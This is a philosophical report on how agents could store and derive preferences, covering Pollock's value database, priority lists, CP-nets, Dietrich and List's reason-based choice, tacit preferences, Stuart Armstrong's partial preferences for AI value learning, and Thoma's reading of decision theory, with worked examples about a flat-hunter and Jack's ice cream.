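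The database also makes preference gaps hard to represent. Pollock acknowledges that a value may be missing either because the agent can compute it or because she doesn't know it. The rules return a number in both cases, and for something entirely unfamiliar the number is 0. So an agent who always followed them would either prefer one member of every pair or be indifferent between the two, even when the pair is the pyramids and the giant panda. Pollock treats the number as an assumption that the agent should give up when she learns better, but the number alone doesn't distinguish considered indifference from ignorance. To represent a gap, the agent would also have to record which values she doesn't know.

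### Ten numbers and half a million preferences

A larger example shows how much such a store can determine. Someone looking for a flat cares about ten features, and the value of each doesn't depend on the others. A quiet street is worth 10 to her, good light 9, a short commute 8, a low rent 7, a garden 6, a lift 5, a balcony 4, a bath 3, a pantry 2 and a working doorbell 1. For simplicity, a world is just a flat with some, all or none of these features. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such worlds, which form 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs.

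Her ten numbers determine how she ranks any two worlds. A quiet flat with none of the other features scores 10, and a noisy one with only a garden and a lift scores 11, so she prefers the noisy one. The possible scores run from 0 to 55, so the 1,024 worlds fall into 56 groups of equal score. She has a strict preference in 509,536 pairs and is indifferent in the remaining 14,240. Ten numbers this small take 40 bits to store, compared with about 8,800 for a ranking stored as a list.

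Ten small numbers stored in forty bits can distinguish at most 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, different orderings. The number of strict orderings of 1,024 worlds is 2,640 digits long, so the ten numbers can express almost none of them. Every method of storage has this limit, because a short code has few possible settings and each setting can stand for only one ordering. An agent can store her preferences compactly only if they follow a pattern, which in this case is addition.

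### Compact schemes without numbers

Pollock argues that a preference ranking could never produce the same saving, because the agent has to add the values of the parts to get the value of a combination, and positions in a ranking can't be added. This is true of a bare ranking, but addition is only one way to rank combinations by their parts, and other ways use only order.

Suppose the flat-hunter ranks her ten features by importance, with the quiet street at the top. To compare two flats, she goes down the list to the first feature that only one of them has, and prefers the flat that has it. Any two different worlds differ in at least one feature, so the list orders all 1,024 worlds and settles all 523,776 pairs without ties. There are about 3.6 million ways to arrange ten features, so the list takes only 22 bits to store, a little over half of what the ten numbers needed.

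Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, study a closely related procedure, in which consumers choose by going through a checklist of desirable properties one after another. They show that this procedure is nearly equivalent to maximising utility, although many economists had contrasted the two. The number of distinctions a consumer can draw grows exponentially with the number of properties she checks, so twenty yes-or-no properties are enough to separate about a million kinds of item. A working-paper version also shows that, as the number of levels in the consumer's ranking increases, the length of the shortest checklist becomes a vanishingly small fraction of that number.

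A priority list does not allow trade-offs, though. Someone who puts the quiet street first will take a quiet flat with nothing else over a noisy one with all nine other features. Few people choose flats that way. The woman with the ten numbers would choose the noisy flat, which scores 45 to the quiet flat's 10. No priority list would give her ranking of flats, but numbers can give the same ranking as a priority list if the top feature is worth 512, the next 256 and so on down to 1.

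Computer scientists use a more flexible scheme called a CP-net. It is a set of rules that each state a preference about one feature, other things being equal, and a rule can depend on the values of other features. For example, Jack could have one rule that one scoop is better than two after a large dinner, and another that two scoops are better than one otherwise. These two rules settle all 8 pairs he could face at the counter, whatever the state of his diet and his suit, but none of the other 112 pairs.

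CP-nets are compact, but they often leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose the flat-hunter has ten rules, each of which ranks having one of the features above lacking it, other things equal. She then prefers one flat to another when it has everything the other has and something more. This ranks 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs of flats, about 11 per cent. The rules do not rank a quiet flat without a garden against a noisy one with a garden, because other things are not equal. She needs further rules about which features matter more to rank such pairs, or her preferences may just be incomplete.

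Pollock's argument therefore rules out the idea that people store their preferences as a list of worlds, but they could still store something ordinal. The problem he began with, how to evaluate plans with uncertain results, gives him a better reason to prefer numbers. The flat-hunter can't use a priority list of features to work out whether a guaranteed garden is better than an even chance of a quiet street. She could also store rankings of gambles, as in the proofs by Ramsey and Savage, but numbers on a cardinal scale would let her compare the two options directly. Because this advantage comes from uncertainty, it would exist even if she had unlimited memory.

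### Desires or preferences?

If Pollock is right about people, none of their preferences is fundamental, because all of them derive from other evaluations. Jack's preference for ice cream over a pickle, for example, derives from the value he places on each. These values look more like desires than preferences, since each concerns a single thing rather than a comparison between two.

Armin Schulz, in *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015), asks whether the mental states that move people to act are fundamentally desires of this kind or comparisons. He thinks neither computational efficiency nor the formal structure of rational choice theory can decide the matter. The flat-hunter's ten numbers could record the strengths of ten desires, or they could record ten comparisons, each between having a feature and lacking it, with the strength of each preference. Efficiency favours neither, because both take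 40 bits and produce the same ordering of the 1,024 worlds.

Schulz's own argument for preferences is that they make it easier to explain certain patterns in people's choices. One could look for such patterns where an item's appeal seems to depend on the other options, because a fixed value for each item would not predict this. The argument depends on the details of the data, and a defender of desires can add rules about how context affects their strength. But it is at least the right kind of argument, because we need evidence about people to learn which store they use, and counting bits only shows which ones a mind has room for.

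### What Pollock's values rest on

Pollock does not think the numbers in the database are a person's most basic evaluations either. He points out that nobody could be born valuing democracy, because that requires the concept of democracy, and people acquire such concepts by learning about the world. So the agent must be able to add values as it learns.

Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad because she expects to enjoy it. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food and she feels frightened among strangers. It would be irrational for her to go on wanting to travel once she noticed this. But she may take years to notice, and until then she will say that she likes foreign travel. Pollock thinks she does like it in one sense, since she has a favourable attitude to it. But the attitude is mistaken, because travel does not make her like the situation she is in.

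Pollock concludes that human evaluation rests on what he calls situation-liking, a feeling of greater or lesser satisfaction with how things are at the moment. The stored number for travel is then something like an estimate of the total amount of this feeling that travel will cause over time. False beliefs can distort the feeling too. Someone in a machine that made him think he had solved a great problem in physics would be content, but Pollock does not take this as a reason to enter the machine. He judges a situation by how much the agent would like it if fully informed about it.

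On this account, a person's most basic evaluative state is neither a comparison nor about any particular thing. But Pollock's arithmetic does not depend on this account. Someone who thinks people value some things for reasons other than satisfaction can still accept that they store values for features and compute the rest.

### A ranking of reasons

Pollock derives preferences from numbers, whereas Dietrich and List, who compared preferences with electrons in their defence of mentalism, derive them from another ranking. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) starts from the idea that people prefer one alternative to another because of certain things that are true of it. Dietrich and List call these motivating reasons. For instance, one reason in favour of a health policy may be that it makes care available to everyone, and another that it makes care cheap for the person choosing.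 The alternatives can be anything from policies to whole possible worlds.

In this theory, the agent has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of reasons. Let M be the set of reasons that motivate her at the moment. She weakly prefers x to y if and only if her weighing relation ranks the reasons in M that are true of x at least as high as the reasons in M that are true of y. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, put the same idea in terms of properties and illustrate it with four cakes, which are sweet or not and healthy or not. The agent ranks the combinations as follows:

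{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

When both properties matter to her, she ranks the sweet, healthy cake first, then the healthy one that isn't sweet, then the sweet, unhealthy one, and then the one that is neither. When only sweetness matters, she is indifferent between the two sweet cakes and prefers both to the others. When only health matters, the same is true of the two healthy cakes. When neither matters, she is indifferent between all four. Her weighing relation stays the same in every case, even though her preferences change.

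Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they meet two conditions, provided that the possible sets of motivating reasons are suitably related. First, the agent must be indifferent between two alternatives if the same motivating reasons are true of both. Second, her preference between two alternatives must stay the same if she gains a new motivating reason that is true of neither. For example, a diner who starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux should not change her preference between two restaurants that serve no wine.

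They call the resulting representation parsimonious, and in one respect it is. With ten possible reasons, there are 1,024 sets of reasons that might motivate the agent, and so up to 1,024 preference orders to describe. A single weighing relation replaces them all. But that relation ranks combinations of the ten reasons, and there can be 1,024 of those too, in which case it is as long as one complete ordering of the flat-hunter's worlds. With 150 reasons there can be 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, so Pollock's problem returns in full.

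Whether this is an objection depends on what the weighing relation is. Dietrich and List describe it as an abstract entity that the agent may not be directly aware of, and they allow several readings. It may consist of judgements that one combination is better than another, but no one could have made or stored enough of these separately. Or it may consist only of dispositions to prefer alternatives with some combinations to alternatives with others. The theory then makes no claim about storage, but something in a finite brain must still produce the dispositions, and it can be small enough to fit there only if the weighing relation has a pattern.

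Dietrich and List call a weighing relation separable if adding the same properties to two combinations never changes which of them ranks higher. With ten properties, the agent then needs to compare only combinations that have no properties in common, which reduces the number of comparisons from 523,776 to 29,524. But this number roughly triples with every additional property, so separability alone only postpones the difficulty. Stronger patterns remove it, because the agent can store something short that generates the whole relation. For an additive relation, this is a table of numbers, much as in Pollock's database. For a relation that follows a priority order over properties, which Dietrich and List mention as a special case, it is a list. Their theory permits these patterns but doesn't require any of them.

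### Can limited attention solve the problem?

Unlike Pollock's theory, Dietrich and List's also allows for the fact that an agent rarely has all her possible reasons in view at once. One explanation they consider for why only some reasons motivate her is that she attends to only a few. To show that their theory is testable, they consider the hypothesis that at most three properties can matter to her at a time. Three properties can be present or absent in 8 combinations, so at any one time she would sort all the possible worlds into at most 8 classes and be indifferent between the worlds in each class.

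This would make even an irregular weighing relation storable. Suppose 150 properties can motivate the agent, but never more than three at once. She then needs to compare two combinations only if they together involve no more than three properties, which leaves about 7.2 million comparisons. At one bit each, ignoring ties, these would occupy less than 1 per cent of a 10⁹-bit memory. But if four properties can matter at once, the number of comparisons rises to about 818 million, which would take up most of the memory.

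Limited attention also means that the agent stores a family of coarse orderings, one for each set of properties that can matter together, instead of one ordering of all worlds by everything she cares about, because all 150 properties never motivate her at once. These coarse orderings may not fit into any single ordering. Dietrich and List describe a buyer who cares about whether a car is fast, big or environmentally friendly, in a market where every car has exactly two of these properties. Her preferences among the three available cars are transitive whichever properties she attends to. But they come from a weighing relation on which fast alone beats big alone, big alone beats environmentally friendly alone, and environmentally friendly alone beats fast alone. If the market also had cars with just one of the properties, this relation would make her preferences cyclic when she had all three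 properties in mind.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that attention solves the problem. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, he treats Dietrich and List's theory as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, an established method that evaluates options by combinations of their attributes, with the added idea that the relevant attributes vary between situations. He objects that they do not give an informative account of what makes a property relevant. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theorist could assume that only the cup's colour mattered and still predict the right preference.

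One remedy Schwarz considers is to define the relevant properties as the agent's reasons for her preference. That rules out the cup, but it weakens the link with attention, because something can be a person's reason even when she isn't attending to it. If so, a limit on how much she can attend to would not limit how many properties shape her preferences, and the calculation with three properties would no longer be justified.

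Schwarz also distinguishes two kinds of reason, which suggests a better way to keep the store small. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but someone who carries one need not care about rain for its own sake. She wants to be warm and dry, and she believes an umbrella will keep her that way when it rains. She doesn't have to store a value for rain, umbrellas or any combination of the two, because her beliefs connect them to the few things she ultimately cares about. This reduces the number of valued features without requiring any limit on attention. It also means that many of the preferences an observer would ascribe to her depend on her beliefs as well as her wants, and can change when the weather forecast changes.

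## Does an agent have preferences it has never formed?

The flat-hunter's ten numbers determine how more than half a million pairs of flats compare, though she may have thought about only a dozen of those pairs. Whether she has preferences about the rest depends on what having a preference requires. A preference is occurrent if the agent is making the comparison now, stored if she has recorded it in memory, and tacit if she has not recorded it but could quickly derive it from what she has recorded.

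### Counting Jack's preferences

Jack has compared two pairs of worlds, the first after a large dinner and the second on an empty stomach. If only occurrent preferences count, he has one preference while thinking about one of these pairs and none while asleep. If stored preferences count too, he has two, whether he is awake or asleep.

How many tacit preferences he has depends on what he stored. If he recorded only the two comparisons, he can derive no others from them. But he may have recorded the general rule that one scoop is better after a large dinner and two are better otherwise, which settles all 8 pairs he could face at the counter. Suppose that, other things being equal, he would also rather not be on a diet and would rather wear old clothes than his suit. He can then derive a preference on 38 pairs. For example, he prefers one scoop in old clothes after a large dinner to two scoops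 in his suit after the same dinner. If he would also rather have eaten a large dinner than not, other things being equal, the total rises to 74. For the remaining pairs, he has to weigh one circumstance against another, which he could do if he stored numbers, as in Pollock's database.

| What Jack has stored | Pairs settled | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons | 2 | 118 |
| The rule about scoops | 8 | 112 |
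| The rule and the wishes about diet and clothes | 38 | 82 |
| The rule and all three wishes | 74 | 46 |
| Numbers for all of these | 120 | 0 |

Economists use structure of this kind to infer many preferences from a few observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes two common assumptions. Preferences are monotone if the consumer always prefers a bundle with more of some good and no less of any other. They are homothetic if a consumer who is indifferent between two bundles stays indifferent when both are scaled by the same factor, for example doubled. Jack's preferences are not monotone, since after a large dinner he prefers one scoop to two. Even where the assumptions fit, the economist makes the inference, but a comparison is tacit only if the consumer can make it herself.

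If Jack recorded only the rule about scoops, he has no stored preferences between worlds, because the rule doesn't compare two worlds. Real people have none either, because nobody has recorded a comparison between two complete descriptions of a world. Someone who counts only recorded comparisons as preferences should therefore accept the odd conclusion that people have preferences between drinks or flats but none between possible worlds.

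### The same problem about belief

Philosophers of mind met a similar difficulty with beliefs in the 1970s. Many of them are representationalists, who hold that believing something normally involves having a mental representation with that content. Eric Schwitzgebel, a critic of this view, illustrates the difficulty in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). Cynthia believes that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She would also agree that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't have a separate representation for each. Even without the large numbers, if her beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as the location, brand and price of the beer, with ten possibilities for each, she has a billion of them, and storing just 1 per cent would take ten million representations.

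Representationalists such as Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986) discussed a solution that divides beliefs into core beliefs, which a person stores explicitly, and tacit beliefs, which she can quickly derive from the core ones. Cynthia might store only the belief about the four bottles and derive the others when she needs them.

Schwitzgebel objects that people can swiftly derive many things they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but before doing the sum, most people don't believe it and are only disposed to. Schwitzgebel cites Robert Audi's 1994 distinction between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates dispositional belief with Harry, who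 believes plaid ties are hideous even when he isn't thinking about ties.

Two of Schwitzgebel's other objections are weaker against tacit preferences than against tacit beliefs. He argues that, since everything follows from a contradiction, a person with any conflicting core beliefs would tacitly believe everything. Conflicting preferences do not imply every other preference. The stamp collector's circular preferences, for example, imply nothing about whether she prefers coffee to tea. Schwitzgebel also objects that nobody has found a realistic way to test which beliefs are core and which are tacit. Differences in how fast Cynthia answers questions about beer and about Lucky Lager might only reflect how long she takes to process the words. Stored and tacit preferences are probably just as hard to tell apart. But this matters only to someone who wants to know how Jack's mind produces a preference,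 since he could have the preference either way.

### Being ready to rank two worlds

Audi's distinction also applies to preferences, but the pairs Jack has never considered fall on both sides of it. Suppose he is wearing his suit after a large dinner and someone asks whether he would like one scoop or two. His reason for choosing one scoop in old clothes was that two would make him overfull, and the suit gives him more reason to choose one, so he can answer immediately. Even if nobody asked, he would be annoyed if a friend brought him two. It is natural to say that he already prefers one.

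Now suppose he has to compare one scoop in old clothes while on a diet with one scoop in his suit with no diet. He has a wish about each circumstance but has never weighed one against the other. He might still answer within a few seconds, but that would not be enough to show that he had the preference all along. If he would have given the opposite answer after seeing a dry-cleaning bill, his attitudes had not fixed the answer, and the question prompted him to form a new preference.

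Jack's case can differ from the sum in a further way. Arithmetic determines whether 3 divides 112, so everyone who calculates correctly reaches the same belief. Only Jack's own attitudes could determine whether he prefers dieting to risking his suit, and they may not. He can then be ready to form some preference between the two worlds without being ready to form any particular one. Hansson's *Preference States* (2001) offers a formal way to describe someone in this position. On the usual definition, two items are comparable only if the agent ranks one of them at least as high as the other. Hansson introduces idealised states of mind in which an agent can treat two items as comparable without accepting either ranking. He does not mean that the agent has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. Jack would be in such a state if he believed he could weigh the diet against the suit but had not yet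 done so.

Some philosophers would reject Audi's distinction because they think mental states are just dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Robert Stalnaker's version of this view in *AI Wellbeing*, an essay on whether AI systems can have desires. Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On a similar account of preference, Jack would have many preferences between options he has never compared. But he would still have to be disposed to choose one option over the other, and in the case of the diet and the suit he isn't.

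A disposition might also exist without any attitude that explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, though its programmers wrote no instruction to do so and nothing that quickly implies one. The pattern results from many other strategies. Similarly, Jack might eat less ice cream in a suit only because the jacket is tight and he eats slowly in it. If every stable pattern of choice counts as a preference, Jack prefers smaller portions when he wears a suit. Mentalists have reason to resist this conclusion, because they take a preference to be something that helps to cause choices, and here the tight jacket causes Jack to eat less.

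### One map, many comparisons

Both solutions so far assume that each comparison needs either its own record or its own derivation. Philosophers including David Lewis have argued that mental representations can instead resemble maps. A map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on, without a separate entry for each fact. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every town at once, whereas someone who stored those distances as sentences would have to revise them one by one.

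Stalnaker's theory of content similarly allows a person to have indefinitely many beliefs by being in one state. He identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The person's state rules out some worlds, and she believes whatever holds in all the worlds left open. But mathematical truths hold in every world, so the theory seems to imply that everyone already believes that 3 does not divide 112. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have followed him.

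Preferences might work like a contour map on which height stands for value. A map that gives the heights of 1,000 places determines which place is higher in each of 499,500 pairs, though the cartographer compared hardly any of them directly. If Jack had such a map for his 16 worlds, a single mental state could contain all 120 preferences. So limited storage doesn't imply that people have few preferences.

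For this reply to apply to real people, the map would have to be small enough to store. Ordinary maps are compact because the ground has only two dimensions, whereas worlds differ along as many dimensions as there are things the agent cares about. A contour map with a separate place for every combination of 150 features would be as impossible to store as Pollock's ranking. A brain can instead store a value for each feature, from which the agent works out the height of a particular world. But she then derives the comparison between worlds, so her preference is again tacit. The analogy with maps holds only if this calculation is so quick and automatic that it resembles looking at a map.

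If Jack's preferences all depend on one map, they should also change together when the map changes. If he stops caring about his suit, for example, every comparison that involved the suit should change at once. If he had instead recorded separate conclusions, he might go on for months taking small portions when he wears a suit, only because he had once decided to. Both kinds of behaviour seem familiar, and perhaps people store some of their preferences in each way.

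It is also hard to leave things open on a map. We can write that there are some lakes east of the mountain without specifying their number or shape, but it is harder to draw them that way. Likewise, a contour map settles how any two places compare in height, so preferences that worked this way would have no gaps. To represent the person who can't compare the pyramids with the panda, we could give her several maps and count only the comparisons on which they all agree. We would then have to explain how these maps together guide her choices.

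### Armstrong's partial preferences

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong developed a criterion for preference that allows for gaps in a person's preferences. He wanted AI systems to be able to work out what people want. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, he describes the first part of this project as identifying people's internal models and getting an AI to understand them. A partial preference is a comparison a person makes within one of these models.

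Armstrong's first definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides the description of a world into two parts. The foreground, y, covers what the person is thinking about, and the background, z, covers everything else. Together they make up the world y + z. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the following judgement, where Z is the set of backgrounds the model covers:

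y⁺ + z is better than y⁻ + z, for every z in Z

Armstrong's example is someone deciding whether to walk or run home. The foreground might include how tired he is and how he would look if he ran. The background includes Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft. He can ignore these only while they stay within a reasonable range, because he would certainly run if Voyager 2 were about to land on him. Armstrong adds that people's assumptions about this range are implicit, incomplete and often wrong.

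The number of preferences the definition gives Jack depends on what belongs in Z. Suppose his foreground is the dinner and the number of scoops. His two judgements settle 8 pairs if his model covers every combination of diet and clothes, but only 2 if it covers just the case with no diet and no suit. He has probably never considered which of these is right, so the definition replaces the question of which preferences he has with the question of how far his mental model extends. This is progress, because we can investigate the model by varying the background and seeing when his judgement changes.

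The definition can't express some very simple preferences, though. Suppose someone thinks that the more people smile, the better the world is. She ranks three people smiling above two and two above one, but the definition compares only two foreground values. In *Toy model piece #1*, Armstrong therefore redefines a partial preference as a preorder, a relation ≤ that is transitive and ranks every world at least as high as itself. Let w(n, v) be a world in which n people smile and v describes everything else. Her preference is then:

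w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) if and only if v = v′ and n ≤ m

For each background v, this puts the worlds in a chain from the fewest smiles to the most, but it never compares worlds with different backgrounds. In a village of ten people, the number of smiles runs from 0 to 10, so each chain has 11 worlds and 55 pairs. With 1,000 possible backgrounds, there are 11,000 worlds and about 60.5 million pairs. Her preference ranks only 55,000 of these pairs, less than 0.1 per cent.

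Armstrong then turns the preorder into a utility function by spacing the worlds in each chain evenly around zero. In a chain of n + 1 worlds, the world k places from the bottom gets the value 2k − n. For example, worlds with zero, one, two and three people smiling get −3, −1, 1 and 3. These values allow comparisons between worlds that the person herself has not compared. One reader, in a comment on *Toy model piece #1*, imagined someone who prefers more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and a country with a good safety net when she is living in extreme poverty. These preferences form separate chains with the same average value, so the method doesn't count poverty as worse overall. Armstrong replied that this person needs a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met.

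Another reader pointed out that the numbers depend on how finely one describes the worlds. Suppose one chain runs A < B < C < D and another X < Y < Z, so D gets 3 and Z gets 2. If we split X into three worlds that differ only in the position of an atom, and the person very slightly prefers some of these to others, the second chain has five worlds and Z gets 4. Z then overtakes D because of a difference hardly anyone would care about. Armstrong would treat the preference about the atom as a separate partial preference with very little weight. Both objections concern the numbers, while the person's own preferences only compare worlds within the same chain.

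Armstrong later thought that preorders allowed too many complicated structures. *Toy model piece #4* replaces them with a function l that takes each world w in some set to one specific worse world, l(w), and never takes two worlds to the same one. In the smiling example, l removes one smile and changes nothing else, and applying it repeatedly produces the chain. Armstrong finds this closer to what people seem to have in their minds. A small mental state can also cover many pairs this way, because a person can grasp "the same, but with one smile fewer" without listing any of the worlds it applies to.

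### One-step hypotheticals

Most of a person's partial preferences are not on her mind at any given moment. To find them, Armstrong uses what he calls one-step hypotheticals. *Simple and composite partial preferences* explains that these are brief descriptions of a situation that lead someone to model it and reach a preference. A friend's question might serve as one.

More formally, each short intervention that could happen to a person now would lead her to use some mental model and make a judgement J within it. J assigns a number to at least one pair of states in the model. The sign of J(s, s′) shows which state she prefers, and its size shows how strongly. Swapping the two states reverses the sign. On this criterion, she has the judgements that these interventions would bring to mind. Armstrong requires each intervention to be short and to come before any of the others, so that it reveals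 how she would react now rather than what a long series of questions could persuade her to think.

Requiring the description to be brief has an advantage he does not emphasise. A short question can mention a suit, a diet and two scoops, but it can't describe a whole possible world. So one-step hypotheticals can reveal preferences between fairly simple things, but they can't reveal most preferences between fully described worlds unless a simpler preference covers them.

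Within these limits, the criterion includes reactions to questions the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Some people's existing views would settle this, but others would have to form a new view. Armstrong accepts that his hypotheticals sometimes reveal existing preferences and sometimes create new ones, and he expects answers to conflict when the wording or timing changes. That may be acceptable for an AI that has to learn from whatever evidence people provide. But a criterion for the preferences someone already has should exclude those that the question creates, however often experiments show this happens.

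The wording can also change which comparison the person makes. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, notes that a waiter who wants to know Jack's preference may ask which option he would like. People also ask which option someone would choose or thinks would be better, and sometimes they only want to know which he would enjoy more. Jack might enjoy two scoops more and still prefer one because of his diet. A hypothetical question about enjoyment would therefore miss his preference in Hausman's sense, which reflects everything he finds relevant.

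Armstrong does limit how much reasoning an answer can involve. The fire at Notre-Dame endangered a relic said to come from the True Cross. Suppose ten firefighters could save it, with a 10 per cent chance that all ten would die. To decide whether they should go in, Armstrong considers the relic's history, the millions who would enjoy it, the firefighters' acceptance of risk and the years they could lose. He treats the danger as roughly equivalent to one certain death and tentatively concludes that the relic isn't worth it. He doesn't count this answer as a partial preference, because he combined several partial preferences across different models to reach it. It would have counted if he had simply thought that no object is worth a human life, because he would have made only one comparison in one model.

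### How much derivation is too much?

Occurrent preferences are too few to explain what people do. If Jack orders one scoop after dinner on five Fridays, a fresh comparison might explain each order, but only something that lasts from week to week can explain why all five were the same. It would also be hard to have intransitive preferences if only occurrent ones counted. The stamp collector who trades in a circle considers one swap at a time, so she would never have all three preferences in the cycle at once. To criticise her for having intransitive preferences, we have to suppose that she still prefers A to B while she is thinking about B and C.

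If derivation were unlimited, people would have far too many preferences. Suppose a chess player knows the rules and prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing. Assuming perfect play on both sides, this determines how good every position is for her. With unlimited derivation, she would count as either preferring one of any two positions or being indifferent between them, even if analysing them would take longer than her lifetime. Similarly, Jack would have a complete ordering of his worlds if he had stored enough numbers. Unlimited derivation therefore restores the ideal ordering wherever the agent's attitudes determine one, and an ideal agent would have to add something only where they do not.

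A limit in between needs some justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that swiftness is a matter of degree, a point it traces to Field and Lycan. That alone is no objection, since tallness is too. But a theorist who counts comparisons that take less than ten seconds still needs to explain why ten seconds should matter. Armstrong's limit of one model is less arbitrary, because it concerns how the person reaches the answer. It does make whether someone has a preference depend on their experience. A museum curator who has often had to weigh old objects against risks to staff may see at once what Armstrong had to reason out. It seems right, though, that she has a preference where he had to form one.

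A theorist could instead set the limit by the time available for a choice. Jack has a few seconds at the counter, while someone buying a house may have months. This limit fits the idea that preferences exist to guide choices, but it implies that Jack loses preferences whenever he is in a hurry, and it doesn't apply to the 112 pairs he could never face. Armstrong remarks in *Toy model #6* that a preference that never affects any decision is in practice no preference at all. This is more plausible as a requirement on the attitudes behind comparisons than on each comparison. Jack's dislike of being overfull affects many of his decisions, even though most of the comparisons it supports never come up. Requiring each comparison to affect a decision of its own would rule out most of his tacit preferences, along with a wish that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

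A better limit would be whether these attitudes already affect the agent as the explicit comparison would, before she makes it. Jack would be annoyed if his friend brought two scoops when he was full and in his suit, so he has that preference. If the chess player reaches a position that is lost against perfect play but hasn't seen why, she feels no alarm, so she does not yet prefer the alternatives. Someone who has never added the digits of 112 would not be surprised to hear that 3 divides it. This test doesn't depend on a particular number of seconds, and it explains why the effort of a comparison matters, since one that takes a long calculation will seldom influence anyone who has not done it. There will still be borderline cases. If Jack has the rule about scoops and the three wishes, he would probably pass the test on most of the 74 pairs they settle. The other 46 require him to weigh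 one circumstance against another, and he would pass only if he already had some sense of how much each matters.

Even if all 74 count as Jack's preferences, they are not all fundamental, because tacit preferences derive from what the agent has stored. An advocate of the realised-state view can therefore accept that Jack has dozens of preferences he has never formed and still hold that he has only a few fundamental ones. To refute her, a critic would need to find a preference, such as a ranking of dieting against risking his suit, that Jack has even though he has stored neither it nor anything that settles it.

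## Do the preferences in decision theory describe mental states at all?

So far, this report has assumed that any preference Jack has between two worlds is a state of his mind. Thoma rejects this assumption in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. She accepts that people have desires and preferences that cause their choices. But she thinks these mostly concern simple things, such as the taste of coffee, whereas the preferences in decision theory compare detailed outcomes. She thinks theorists should treat the theory's preferences as a summary of what an agent chooses or would choose. If she is right, it is no problem for the theory that Jack has never ranked his 16 worlds, because the theory doesn't describe his mental states.

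### The argument from detail

People ordinarily explain an action by citing a desire and a belief. A woman drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in it. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology, and many of them regard decision theory as a more precise version of it. That seems to require mentalism, since a pattern of choices can't be someone's reason for choosing. Thoma's argument against this runs as follows:

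1. Everyday explanations cite attitudes to coarse-grained objects, such as "that I drink some coffee".
2. The preferences in decision theory have fine-grained objects, because people's choices are consistent only when the theorist describes the options in detail.
3. So if these preferences are mental states, the theory ascribes attitudes to fine-grained objects.
4. People often choose intentionally and rationally without having such attitudes.
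5. Even when people do have them, citing them explains very little.
6. So theorists should read the theory's preferences as patterns of choice, and infer from these patterns the coarser attitudes that explain them.

The flatmate's problem with coffee and tea illustrates the first two premises. A wish to stay calm for a meeting explains the choice of tea, but a consistent ranking requires outcomes to be described in much more detail.

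For the fourth premise, Thoma describes a morning with no meeting and no hurry. The coffee drinker is still tired, thinks only of delicious coffee, and makes some. She has never considered the outcome "coffee on a day when I have no important meeting, am not running late, and so on", although she might form an attitude to it if someone asked. Yet she would not have made coffee before a meeting, so no consistent ranking fits her choices unless its outcomes specify whether she has a meeting. A behavioural model can use such outcomes, but a mentalist who uses them has to ascribe to her an attitude that she doesn't seem to have.

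Her choice is still intentional, because she makes coffee for a reason, namely its taste. Suppose making coffee means she leaves the house five minutes later than making tea would. The model has to include this delay, because on some mornings it would change her choice. But even if she foresees the delay, she doesn't intend it. Her choice can also be rational. If she cares a little about the effects of caffeine on her health but more about the taste, coffee serves her desires best on balance, whether or not she weighs them that morning. Thoma suggests that someone used to making quick decisions may think only of considerations that are likely to make a difference.

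A mentalist can reply that something must weigh the considerations, or the agent's choices would not be so consistent from day to day. Thoma accepts that there may be an unconscious process that does this and stops the agent from making coffee before a meeting. But she thinks the process can lead directly to a choice, without first producing an attitude to the whole outcome. She cites decision field theory, a psychological model in which the agent evaluates one aspect of an option at a time and adds the result to her earlier evaluations. The agent's attention moves between aspects at random until the evaluation reaches a threshold and she chooses, so she may choose before considering everything that could have mattered to her. This model does involve a mental state that evaluates the option, but the evaluation covers only the aspects the agent has attended to so far.

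Thoma supports the fifth premise with the example of a child who swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another. If an adult asks why and the child answers "because I preferred it", the adult learns nothing. A complete list of the new card's features would not help, since the adult still wouldn't know whether the child took the card because of a particular feature or in spite of it. A liking for pretty cards or a wish to complete a set would explain this swap and help to explain others.

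A mentalist might say that the child's whole pattern of preferences explains more than a single preference does. Thoma agrees, but she thinks the corresponding pattern of choices is just as informative. The two patterns differ only if the child chooses against her preferences, and in that case her preferences don't explain what she does.

### Does a preference have to work like a desire?

Thoma's argument assumes that if preferences are mental states, they must do what desires do in everyday explanation. She attributes this view to functionalists such as Dietrich and List, who identify a mental state by the role it plays. Beck replies that functionalists can take the role from the best scientific theory instead of from folk psychology, as many do. If economics needs a state that responds to everything relevant and determines choice, the coffee drinker's preference can be the whole mechanism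 that produces her choices.

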